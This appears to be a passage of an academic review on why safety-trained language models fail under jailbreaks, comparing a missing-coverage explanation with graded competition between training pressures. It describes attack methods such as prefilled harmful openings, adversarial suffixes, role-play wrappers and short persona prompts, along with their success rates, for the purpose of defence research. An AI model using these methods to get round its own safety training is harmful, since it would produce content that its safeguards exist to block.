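*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses premise 1 to choose training data. The researchers wrapped harmful requests in role-play, in text added before or after them, or in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They then trained the model to treat the wrapped prompt as it treated the plain one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls jailbreaks failures of "invariance", because the added text changes the response while the harmful intent stays the same.

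This comparison shows that the added text matters, but a wrapper changes several things at once. It can make the prompt less familiar, strengthen the instruction to comply, change how the response begins, or supply an apparent reason to help. *HARC* found that three attacks had different effects on a model's internal signals as it processed the prompt. DAN, a role-play attack, suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works, turned the harmfulness signal negative while activating the refusal signal. CodeAttack suppressed both. All three attacks can satisfy premise 1, so satisfying it does not show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway.

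### What would refute premise 2

Premise 2 is true by definition if coverage is behavioral. In any other sense it is an empirical generalization that could be false. For a context s, let c(s) be a measure of how well safety training covers s, with τ as the threshold for counting as covered. Premise 2 then says that

if c(s) ≥ τ, then P(refuse | s) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a small rate of failure that the premise tolerates. With c, τ and ε fixed in advance, a counterexample is a context with c(s) ≥ τ in which the model refuses with probability below 1 − ε. One harmful response is not enough, because attackers can try repeatedly. A model that complies 1% of the time will do so at least once in 20 independent attempts about 18% of the time.

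Successful patches make premise 2 plausible as a rough generalization. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own outputs, which reduced the attack success rate on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. Millière notes that two well-known attacks no longer worked on ChatGPT, and says that developers can fine-tune models to resist attacks they have discovered. But a patch that works doesn't necessarily show what caused the vulnerability.

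The same experiments show that the premise must define coverage by more than which prompts are in the training data. Irpan and colleagues also used their pairs to train Gemini's internal activity on the wrapped prompt to match its activity on the plain one. Averaged over two test sets, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time after this training and 5.7% after training on outputs. The model trained on internal activity also answered more of the harmless prompts that look harmful, 88.3% against 75.5%. If coverage depends only on which prompts are in the data, the two models have the same coverage even though their results differ widely.

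Han and colleagues likewise found that the training method mattered when the training prompts stayed the same. A model that learned from its own responses to jailbreak prompts resisted new attacks better than one that learned to copy a fixed set of refusals. Response coverage may be the reason. Unlike the fixed refusals, the model's own responses can include the beginnings of harmful answers, so training can correct the model after a bad start.

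Two fine-tuning experiments come closer to a counterexample. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, then tested it on 50 other requests with 20 attempts each. They kept the refusals the same and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training data. The conversation counts below follow from the proportions they report.

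| Ordinary conversations | Share of refusals in the data | Past-tense attack success | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 900 | 30% | 0% | 61% |
| About 3,500 | 10% | 2% | 32% |
| About 7,500 | 5% | 0% | 22% |
| About 19,300 | 2% | 24% | 6% |

If coverage is the number of refusal examples, all four models had the same coverage, and refusal weakened only in the model with the most training in ordinary helpfulness, which looks like competition. But if coverage is the share of refusals in the data, that model also had the least coverage, so the result doesn't contradict premise 2. The 24% also overstates how often refusal failed, since a success rate of about 1.4% per attempt would produce it if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The high refusal rates on harmless requests further complicate the result, because some of the models may have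 resisted the attack by becoming reluctant in general.

In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) studied harmful requests that break off mid-sentence, which invites the model to finish the sentence before it refuses. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to refuse abruptly on three kinds of unfinished prompt. Attack success fell clearly for phrases that introduce a method, but stayed near its earlier level for other kinds, including some that were in the training data. If coverage means inclusion in the training data, this result is a candidate counterexample to the argument that every conflict is a coverage gap.

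Kim and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a "fundamental conflict" between abrupt refusal and the model's pretrained tendency to continue a sentence coherently. Alternatively, the model may have learned to detect distinctive phrases but still treated common ones, such as "for example", as harmless text. On this second interpretation, the prompts were in the training data but lacked representational coverage, because the model never learned to represent them as harmful. The experiment therefore counts against premise 2 if coverage means inclusion in the training data, but not if it means representational coverage.

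A cleaner test would measure coverage of the response as well as the prompt. It would also confirm that the safety training worked by checking that the model refuses other harmful requests in the same kind of context. Synthetic tasks make this easier because the researcher controls all the data. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) used such tasks to build both kinds of jailbreak. Its conflict prompts combine a safe task with an unsafe one, while its mismatched prompts use task symbols that never appear in the safety data. The test would look for a conflict prompt that the model still answers even though the safety data included that exact combination of tasks.

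Even that result would refute only premise 2. To attribute the failure to the conflict, the researcher would also need to show that the model refuses a second prompt with equal coverage and a weaker pull toward answering. Otherwise the model might have failed for another reason, such as the difficulty of handling two tasks at once.

The two main replies to the reduction thesis imply different counterexamples. One reply is that the pressures are graded. If so, there should be contexts where safety training made an answer less likely but a stronger pressure to answer outweighed it. It is difficult to show that training covered such a context rather than reaching it too weakly. The other reply is that conflicts occur inside the training distribution. If so, the model should still answer some prompts drawn from the same source as the safety data. Those prompts are covered by construction, but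 the researcher must also show that training covered the point in the response where refusal failed.

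## Evidence that conflict jailbreaks exploit missing training

Two studies from 2024 give the reduction thesis its best support. One found that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly at the start of a response, which leaves a gap in the training just after any opening the prompt demands. The other built conflict attacks and mismatch attacks separately in an artificial language, and found that successful attacks of both kinds escaped safety training in much the same way.

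### Where safety training changes the model

Qi and colleagues measured how far a chat model's predictions depart from its base model's at each position in a response. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark. They then ran both models through these answers one token at a time and compared their predictions for the next token. The difference at position k is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

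D(k) = Σ π_chat(v | x, y_<k) log [π_chat(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k)]

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary, x is the request, and y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k. D(k) is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did. Some of the divergence may be unrelated to refusal, because the chat models had received instruction tuning as well as safety training. Qi and colleagues also point out that divergence does not show whether a change made the model safer.

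Safety training can produce refusals by changing only the first few tokens of a response, because refusals open so uniformly and pretraining supplies the rest. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests. Starting the base models' responses with the same refusal opening lowered the rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The words "I cannot" alone lowered Llama's rate to 16.4%.

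The probability of a harmful answer h splits into two factors, where h₁ is its first token and h_>1 is everything after it:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h_>1 | x, h₁)

Safety training can reduce the product π(h₁ | x) π(h_>1 | x, h₁) to zero by reducing the first factor to zero, even if the second stays at 1. Such a model would pass an ordinary refusal test but have no defense against an attacker who got h₁ into the response.

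Qi and colleagues tested this by starting a chat model's response with the first tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. As they added more tokens, the share of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 42.1% after five tokens and 57.0% after 40.

Reinforcement learning rarely reaches the positions that follow a harmful opening, because a model that refuses from the first word almost never produces one. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't cover them either, because people do not naturally write demonstrations that start to answer a harmful request and then refuse.

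A separate experiment confirmed that a model's safety depends heavily on its opening tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, six training steps raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. They then repeated the attack with a training objective that strongly constrained changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens. By the end of training, the rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning.

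This evidence explains only part of a demanded-opening attack. According to Wei and colleagues, the model first complies with the demand to write the opening and then continues from it. Qi and colleagues wrote the opening themselves, so their result covers only the continuation. In the full attack, the model must also produce the first token of the opening, at the position where safety training changes its predictions most. A gap later in the response cannot explain why it does so. A defender of the reduction thesis must therefore also appeal to a gap in prompt coverage, such as a lack of training examples that combine harmful requests with demands about how to begin.

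### Training the model to recover

If missing training causes the weakness, supplying that training should remove it. Qi and colleagues built "safety recovery examples," each containing a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. The text is incoherent, so a person or model would be unlikely to write it.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such cases. The refusal came at the start of the response half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text otherwise. To preserve the model's ordinary behavior, they also trained it on its own earlier responses to harmless instructions. Attack success rates before and after fine-tuning were as follows.

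| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens supplied | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens supplied | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

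The training also made the model diverge more from the base model at later positions in harmful answers. The trained model's scores on six tests of general ability changed by at most 2.3 percentage points.

The reduction thesis predicts the drop for supplied openings. The optimized suffix is closer to a conflict jailbreak, because the attacker searches for a string that makes an affirmative opening as likely as possible. That attack still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests. Either another generalization gap remains, perhaps because the suffix is unfamiliar, or the pull toward an affirmative opening can still make a model comply after it has learned to recover from one. Qi and colleagues do not claim that shallow alignment explains every vulnerability.

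A more basic problem with the before-and-after comparison is that any extra training on refusals might have made the model refuse more, wherever in the response the refusals came. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) controls for this by fine-tuning versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data, given equal weight each time. One version learned to refuse the plain requests, and another learned to refuse after 50 tokens of a harmful answer. When the attacker supplied 25 tokens of harmful text, the attack succeeded 75.3% of the time against the version trained on plain requests and 3.8% of the time against the version trained to refuse partway through an answer.

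This is the clearest evidence that the position of the training matters. The protection also weakened in contexts unlike those used in training, as a coverage explanation predicts. With 100 tokens of harmful text, twice the length used in training, the attack succeeded 20.9% of the time against the version trained to recover. Lyu and colleagues also inserted harmful text partway through a refusal, which worked 18.4% to 34.3% of the time, depending on the length of the insertion. Against a third version, trained on such interruptions, it worked 2.7% to 5.9% of the time.

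But the control does not fully separate which cases the training covered from how much it changed the model. Llama-2-7B-Chat already refused plain harmful requests, so training on them probably changed it little. Refusing after 50 tokens of a harmful answer was new to the model, so training on those examples would have changed it more.

### Conflict and mismatch in an artificial language

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues controlled all the training data by inventing a language. Each input contains two task tokens, which name operations, and a string of text tokens for the operations to act on. They separated tasks from text because "design" is harmless when applied to a bicycle and harmful when applied to a bomb. The text comes from a tree-shaped grammar. The researchers marked some branches as mostly safe and others as mostly unsafe, and specified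 which tasks counted as unsafe with each.

The study trained a small model of about three million parameters to carry out the operations, then safety-trained it to output a "null" token, equivalent to a refusal, whenever a combination was unsafe. It compared three methods of safety training. Supervised training used only the correct responses, direct preference optimization (DPO) used pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and unlearning lowered the probability of the unsafe response while teaching the safe one.

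They built two kinds of conflict attack. A *task conflict* asks for a safe operation and an unsafe one in the same input. A *text conflict* uses text drawn from a point in the tree above both kinds of branch, so the same operations are safe for some of the text and unsafe for the rest. The mismatch attack uses one of two task tokens that the researchers left out of the safety data, each of which does the same thing as a token they included.

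The table shows how accurately the model carried out the instructions, so a higher score means a more successful attack.

| Safety training | Learning rate | Plain unsafe input | Task conflict | Text conflict | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Higher | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| DPO | Lower | 40.7% | 56.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Unlearning | Higher | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
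| Unlearning | Lower | 31.2% | 51.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Supervised | Higher | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised | Lower | 72.8% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |

These scores overlap with the scores for outputting the null token, since every version also scored at least 99.6% on the latter for plain unsafe inputs. They therefore aren't simply the share of inputs on which refusal failed, and the right baseline for the attacks is the plain unsafe column. Under DPO at the higher learning rate, for example, the task conflict raised the score by about 20 points over that baseline and the text conflict by about 85.

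Jain and colleagues then measured how strongly different inputs activated ΔW, the change that safety training made to a layer's weights. Plain unsafe inputs activated it strongly, while safe inputs hardly did. Successful attacks also barely activated it, and the text conflict activated it about as little as safe inputs did. The model's internal states on safe inputs were also closer to its states on successful attacks than to its states on plain unsafe inputs. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model processes a successful jailbreak as if it were a safe input.

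This supports step 4 of the reduction argument, the claim that conflict adds nothing to the explanation. If safety training does not affect the model's response to an input, the model has a tendency to answer and none to refuse, even though a person reading the prompt would see two conflicting demands.

### What the synthetic attacks leave open

The conflict attacks were outside the safety data by design. The study defines an input as unsafe when both of its tasks are unsafe and safe when both are safe, so a mixed pair fits neither definition. The safety data also took its text from one kind of branch at a time, so text drawn from above both kinds would have been new too. The study therefore compares an untrained token with untrained combinations. It shows that conflicts can fall in coverage gaps, but not that they must, because it includes no conflict that the safety data covered.

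Jain and colleagues also restricted the internal analysis to successful attacks. Suppose ΔW responds strongly to some attacks and weakly to others, and the model refuses when the response is strong. Discarding the refusals would then leave mostly attacks with a weak response, which would look like safe prompts even if the tendency to refuse varied smoothly. This matters most for the task conflict, where most attacks failed under DPO. A fair test would measure ΔW's response to failed attacks of the same kind.

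The finding is informative despite the selection, because successful attacks could still have activated ΔW strongly, and the researchers did not find that pattern. But successful task conflicts moved less toward the safe inputs than the other two attacks did, so the model may still have responded to them partly as unsafe inputs. Later studies of larger models also separate recognition of harm from the tendency to refuse, which this analysis does not do.

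A higher learning rate strengthens training without adding data, which gives another way to tell the attacks apart. Under DPO and unlearning, the higher rate lowered scores by 26 to 29 points on plain unsafe inputs and by 24 or 25 on task conflicts, while scores on text conflicts and mismatch attacks rose slightly. The effect of stronger training on the same examples therefore carried over almost fully to task conflicts, but not to the other attacks.

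The text conflict behaved like the mismatch attack, as the reduction thesis requires, but the task conflict behaved like an input that safety training had reached too weakly. A defender of the thesis could call that a partial gap, but coverage would then have to include how strongly training affects a context as well as whether training reaches it.

### Making the safety update larger

Jain and colleagues also changed the strength of safety training after it had finished. They set the weights to

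W(α) = W₀ + αΔW

where W₀ is the weights before safety training. At α = 0 the model has no safety training, and at α = 1 it is the safety-trained model. Values above 1, which they tested up to 1.5, extend the same change further. For the model with supervised safety training, this reduced vulnerability to jailbreaks while preserving performance on safe inputs.

Robustness improved without any new training examples, so data coverage did not change. If ΔW had no effect on an attack, multiplying it by 1.5 would still have no effect. The improvement therefore suggests that safety training already affected some successful attacks, but too weakly to produce a refusal. This reasoning is only approximate in a deep network, where changing one layer also changes the input to the next, but it favors weak training effects over missing data coverage as the explanation for those attacks.

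The result has a narrow scope, since Jain and colleagues did not see the same trend with DPO or unlearning. Supervised training was the weakest of the three methods and left the model with a score of 51.6% on plain unsafe inputs even at the higher learning rate. Enlarging its update may have helped mainly because the original training was inadequate. With the stronger methods, the jailbreaks that still succeeded may have used inputs that ΔW did not affect, which fits the reduction thesis better.

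Someone who defends the thesis and measures coverage by the model's internal states can accept all of this and say that a larger update covers more inputs. But training would then cover a context only if it changed the model enough there. The more the definition of coverage depends on the size of that change, the closer the thesis comes to the claim that models fail to refuse where the push toward refusal is too weak.

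### Missing data or unfinished learning

A later paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen et al., 2025), attributes the shallowness of safety training to how training distributes its updates. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that control them receive a learning signal from many parts of the response, while later tokens receive a weaker signal. On this account, safety training begins to change the model's preferences at later positions but does not finish.

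Bach and colleagues' most useful experiment involved no new training. At each step of a response, they found the tokens that the base model preferred more than the chat model did, and lowered those tokens' scores in proportion to the difference. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the success rate of attacks that supply a harmful opening for the response from 47.5% to 0.2%.

If the chat model and its base model made the same predictions after a harmful opening, this method would have nothing to amplify. The divergence between them fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones, but it did not disappear. This suggests that the later positions are undertrained, and that the chat model's predictions still shift toward safety there, but usually too little to prevent a harmful response. However, the difference between the models also reflects instruction tuning, and most of the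 tokens the base model preferred were punctuation, formatting and common words, so some of what the method amplified may have had no direct connection to safety.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang et al., 2026) also reports a defense that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and achieved a refusal rate near 100% against supplied harmful text dozens to thousands of tokens long. The model must therefore have been able to refuse at those depths, even though it ordinarily did not. But an intervention can restore refusal by returning the model to a state that training covered, so the result does not show that a push toward refusal was active before the intervention.

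Bach and colleagues turned their method into a training procedure that performed about as well as recovery examples. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reduced the success rate of supplied openings from 23.0% to 0.5%, compared with 0.8% for recovery examples. Their procedure also used 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which supplied the contexts that ordinary training lacks, so the comparison is not evidence for unfinished learning over missing data. On newer models the improvement was large but incomplete, from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen-3-8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

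Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation of how the data shapes the updates. Once a response has begun as a refusal, the base model can already predict the rest, so training on the later tokens changes it little. If the model gives probability p to the correct next token, the usual training loss pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore gets a fiftieth of the push of one with a probability of 0.5.

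Lyu and colleagues prove that updates concentrate on early tokens if the base model gives the correct later tokens a probability near 1. Their measurements support a weaker claim. The probability of the correct token rose sharply after the first few positions, but they describe values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. At an average of 0.5, the updates on later tokens would be weaker but still substantial.

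On this account, missing data and weak updates are parts of the same problem. Ordinary safety data does contain refusal tokens late in a response, but they follow other refusal tokens, so the model already predicts them well and learns little from them. A recovery example puts a refusal after harmful text, where the model gives it low probability, so the same training method produces a large update. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) reports a similar pattern in preference data: the signal that distinguishes the preferred response is often concentrated in its early tokens. A dataset of long responses can therefore teach the model little about later positions.

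*ShallowDefend* (2026) suggests that where the change occurs depends on how the training is designed. The paper describes current safety alignment as shallow, and trains a model to assess a request and commit to a decision before replying. The resulting divergence was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision, and faded afterward. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on what replaced it. The reply still depended on an earlier commitment, but that commitment was now the decision rather than the first few words of a refusal.

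Young (2026) argues in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that more data or better optimization would not solve the problem under the standard objective, which minimizes expected harm while keeping the model close to its base. He proves that the update at each position depends on how much the token chosen there affects the expected harm. If the opening already determines whether a response is harmful, later tokens don't change the expected harm, so the harm term produces no update at their positions.

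Young proposes adding a penalty for failing to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. The penalty changes the objective, but it also supplies contexts that are rare in ordinary training, because it is averaged over a chosen set of harmful openings. Young presents the analysis as a theoretical basis for training on recovery examples. The proposal therefore blurs the distinction between a new objective and new data.

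His solution also gives a reason to doubt premise 2, the claim that refusal wins wherever safety training covers a context. Let p₀ be the base model's probability of beginning to recover at a given point, and let β be the strength of the penalty there. After training, the probability p satisfies

log [p / (1 − p)] = log [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] + β

Suppose p₀ is 0.1%. The trained model begins to recover at that point about 2% of the time with β = 3 and about 52% of the time with β = 7. Safety training includes the same harmful opening in both cases. With β = 3, it makes recovery about 20 times as likely, but the model still usually continues the harmful answer.

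## A model of graded competition between training pressures

Young's formula for recovering from a harmful opening adds a push from training to a tendency the base model already had. The first reply to the reduction thesis extends this idea to jailbreaks generally. Training pressures vary in strength, so the pressure to refuse can be fully present in a context and still be outweighed by a stronger pressure to answer. The standard objective for preference training makes this reply precise.

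### From the objective to the odds of an answer

Preference training with a reference-model penalty maximizes the average, over the model's own responses y to a prompt x, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

As before, r is the reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model and β sets the size of the penalty. A larger β therefore weakens the effect of the reward, whereas in Young's formula a larger β meant more safety.

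Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the expression into

−β log [π(y | x) / (π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The product π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) does not generally sum to 1 over all responses, so it is not yet a probability. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), gives

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective now equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. Under π*, the probability of a response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

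To get from single responses to jailbreaks, sort the responses into those that comply and those that refuse, and leave unclear ones aside. Suppose for simplicity that every compliant response earns the reward r_C and every refusal earns r_R. Z(x) cancels when we divide one probability by the other, which leaves

L(x) = L₀(x) − m(x), where m(x) = (r_R − r_C)/β

L(x) is the log-odds of compliance in the trained model, or the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of complying to the probability of refusing. The probability of complying is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−L(x))). L₀(x) is the log-odds of compliance in the reference model, and m(x) is the safety margin. If rewards vary within each group, the equation still holds, with r_C and r_R as weighted averages that favor the highest-scoring responses.

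The equation also holds partway through a response, with every probability conditional on the text so far. The margin after a harmful opening then depends on how much more reward the model gets for switching to a refusal than for continuing. If the reward is the same either way, the margin at that point is zero, which is the case Young analyzed.

The reference model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, which may already have taught it to refuse. If so, L₀ includes some of the effect of safety training, and m measures only what the preference stage added.

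### Losing with the margin intact

The numbers below are invented to show how the two terms interact.

| Case | Reference log-odds | Safety margin | Trained log-odds | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | +1 | 7 | −6 | 0.25% |
| Pure coverage gap | +1 | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| Demanded opening, margin retained | +9 | 7 | +2 | 88% |
| Same opening, larger margin | +9 | 15 | −6 | 0.25% |

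In the pure gap, the attacker finds a context where safety training has no effect, so the model behaves like its reference model. With the demanded opening, safety training has exactly the same effect as on the plain request. The reference model would refuse such a prompt about once in 8,100 attempts, and the trained model refuses about once in eight. Safety training has made refusal almost a thousand times as likely, but the model still usually complies. The margin would have to rise to 15 to bring compliance back to 0.25%.

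An attack's success rate is not enough to tell these cases apart. If an opening raised the reference log-odds only to +8 and the margin were 7, compliance would be 73%, the same as in the pure gap. Compliance would also be 73% in a mixture where the reference log-odds rise to +4 and the margin falls to 3. Distinguishing the cases requires measuring the trained model and the reference model on the same prompt.

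An increase of 8 in the reference log-odds multiplies the odds of complying by about 3,000. Experiments with the reverse manipulation, in which Qi and colleagues began base models' responses with a refusal, suggest that a few words can have an effect nearly that large. If every response that isn't harmful counts as a refusal, the drops in harmful responses they measured amount to shifts of about 4.6 in log-odds for Llama and 6.4 for Gemma. An affirmative opening may have a weaker effect than a refusal, and an attacker who can only ask for the opening must also get the model to write it.

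### Is the objective the root cause?

Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the training objective, so they argue that even if current safety training were executed ideally, it would leave weaknesses that more data and scale cannot fix. As evidence, they note that the same attack principles worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, although particular prompts needed changes. This evidence is weak because the two models' safety data could have shared the same gaps. Their argument from the form of the objective is better, and *InfAlign* (2024) describes the objective in similar terms, as multitasking between the supervised stage and the reward.

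The log-odds equation supports part of this claim. The objective explains why the training pressures compete, but the outcome also depends on the data. L₀ appears in full whatever the safety data contain, so an attacker who raises it by 8 raises the trained model's log-odds by 8 unless the margin also grows. The margin is a reward gap divided by β. Only β belongs to the objective alone, because developers learn the reward gap from data comparing responses. In the demanded-opening case, they could reach a margin of 15 by cutting β to a little under half its value or by training the reward model so that the reward gap in favor of refusal is about twice as large.

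Wei and colleagues suggest that a full solution may require building human values into pretraining. In the equation, this would lower L₀, so safety training would have less to overcome. The equation omits InstructGPT's pretraining term, which acts on ordinary text and can influence the response to a harmful request only because the same weights handle both.

Competition can also happen inside the reward when a single score reflects both helpfulness and harmlessness, as in Bai and colleagues' mixed preference model. Suppose β is 0.1, harmlessness favors refusal by 1.0, and helpfulness favors answering by 0.3. The net reward gap is 0.7, and dividing it by β gives a margin of 7. If a persuasive reason for the request raises the helpfulness advantage to 0.9, the margin falls to 1, even though the harmlessness part of the reward has not changed. If the reference log-odds favor complying by 1,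 the model now complies half the time. A small margin therefore doesn't prove that harmlessness training failed to generalize to that context. OpenAI's newer method of multiplying the two scores limits this kind of competition.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, went further and changed the penalty that pulls the trained model toward the reference model. They write that "this regularization is exactly the problem", because it anchors the trained model to whatever the reference model would do with a harmful prompt. Their objective leaves the reward and the trained model's prompt unchanged, but gives the reference model a safer version of any harmful prompt. In the simplest form, this is the original prompt preceded by a sentence asking for a response in line with ethical standards. At the optimum, the change replaces L₀(x) with L₀(x_s), where x_s is the safer version.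 If the reference model is less inclined to comply with x_s than with x, the trained model has a lower baseline tendency to comply.

The test of this idea used a form of direct preference optimization, starting from a public fine-tuned model and a public preference dataset. The table shows attack success rates averaged over 11 methods, one of which sends the plain request.

| Training | HarmBench requests | AdvBench requests |
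|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before preference training | 44.5% | 40.1% |
| Ordinary preference training | 42.0% | 28.4% |
| Safer reference, best of four prefixes | 37.0% | 20.9% |
| Safer reference, weakest prefix | 41.9% | 29.0% |
| Best prefix applied to harmless prompts too | 43.3% | 31.5% |

With the best prefix, the amended objective reduced the success of every attack on HarmBench, and the model's score on a helpfulness test fell only from 6.8 to 6.6. The training prompts and preferred responses were the same as in ordinary training, so a definition of coverage based only on the safety data would not predict the improvement.

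The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the objective. The benefit disappeared when Su and colleagues applied the prefix to every prompt, so it depended on knowing which prompts were harmful. That information came from GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of the prompts, which ordinary training did not use. The improvement was also not specific to conflict jailbreaks, since the success rate of plain requests on HarmBench fell from 27.5% to 23.5%. The initial 27.5% means that the starting model had weak safety training. Changing the anchor made this model somewhat safer in general, but most of the attacks that had worked before still worked.

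### Behavior that training weakens but does not remove

The optimum multiplies each reference probability by a positive number. Su and colleagues point out that any harmful response with some probability under the reference model therefore keeps some probability after training. Harmful text would remain possible even without the penalty, because a language model computes token probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero. The size of the remaining probability and how far a prompt can raise it are what matter.

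An attacker who tries often enough can exploit even a small remaining chance of compliance, but that is a residual failure in a context where the model nearly always refuses. The reply from graded competition requires a prompt that makes the model usually comply.

Su and colleagues offer a theorem about such prompts. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is what the attacker wants to know about, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker can change only the query. For a given harmful concept, they treat the model's output as a point in the space of probability distributions over n possible responses. The point is in the harmful zone if harmful responses have a total probability above a small threshold. If rewording can move the point a distance of up to s toward that zone, then the chance of finding a jailbreak, taken over the models that training might produce, is at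 least

1 − γ [1 − Φ(a + s√(n − 1))]

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and a increases with the number of harmful responses among the n. The factor γ is the highest density of aligned models, relative to a uniform spread over all possible distributions, in the region too safe for the attacker to escape from.

The bound is close to 1 when harmful responses are numerous and γ is modest. But safety training is meant to concentrate models in the very safe region, which raises γ. If γ is large enough, the bound drops below zero and guarantees nothing. The theorem also takes the attacker's reach, s, as given. A query could have this reach because safety training missed it or because it overpowers safety training, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two. A defender of the reduction thesis can therefore accept the theorem.

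An earlier theorem gives an account of where the attacker's reach comes from. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight α, and a well-behaved component, with weight 1 − α. Safety training makes α small. Each sentence in a prompt is evidence about which component is speaking, and the model updates the weights as Bayes' rule would. Let d be the minimum average amount by which a sentence typical of the bad component favors it over the good one, measured in log-odds. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of

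[log(1/α) + log(1/δ) + log 4] / d

sentences brings the model's average behavior within δ of the bad component's level, or makes it worse than that.

Here too, the competition is in log-odds. Safety training sets the starting log-odds of the bad component at roughly −log(1/α), and each well-chosen sentence adds about d. For Llama models and behaviors such as disagreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and d at 5 to 20. With log(1/α) = 18, d = 5 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of between four and five sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer would lengthen that prompt by less than a sentence and a half.

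They checked the prediction on Llama 2 13B chat. Since nobody can extract a component from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its text as the prompt. The chat model's behavior turned negative after about three sentences, close to what they predicted from their fitted values. In a model without safety training, the estimate of d was about a fifth as large. They conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, which would partly offset the benefit. They tested traits such as disagreeableness, but not refusals of dangerous requests.

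The proof depends heavily on the mixture assumption. A model that ignores its prompt and writes something harmful in 1% of its responses has a positive probability of harmful behavior, but no prompt can raise that probability. The theorem does not apply to this model because it has no component that stays bad whatever the prompt contains. The theorem might also not apply, for the same reason, to a model that could disregard part of a prompt or abandon a bad persona halfway through a conversation.

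The reduction thesis depends on whether safety training can teach a model to do this. Wolf and colleagues' framework represents safety training as a change in α and assumes a bad component that stays bad after every prompt. A defender of the thesis can answer that training on long, hostile prompts would change how the model responds to them, so that no such component remained. Because the proof assumes otherwise, it gives no evidence about whether this would happen.

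Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, extend the residual argument to models with safety filters. They assume that alignment makes harmful responses less likely but none impossible, and argue that a filter that can sample the model only a limited number of times will let some through. In one test, a filter sampled up to 64 responses and kept the one with the lowest risk score. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the rate of harmful outputs was 42% with one sample, 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a 120-billion-parameter model, the rates at the same sample counts were 24%, 12% and 9%.

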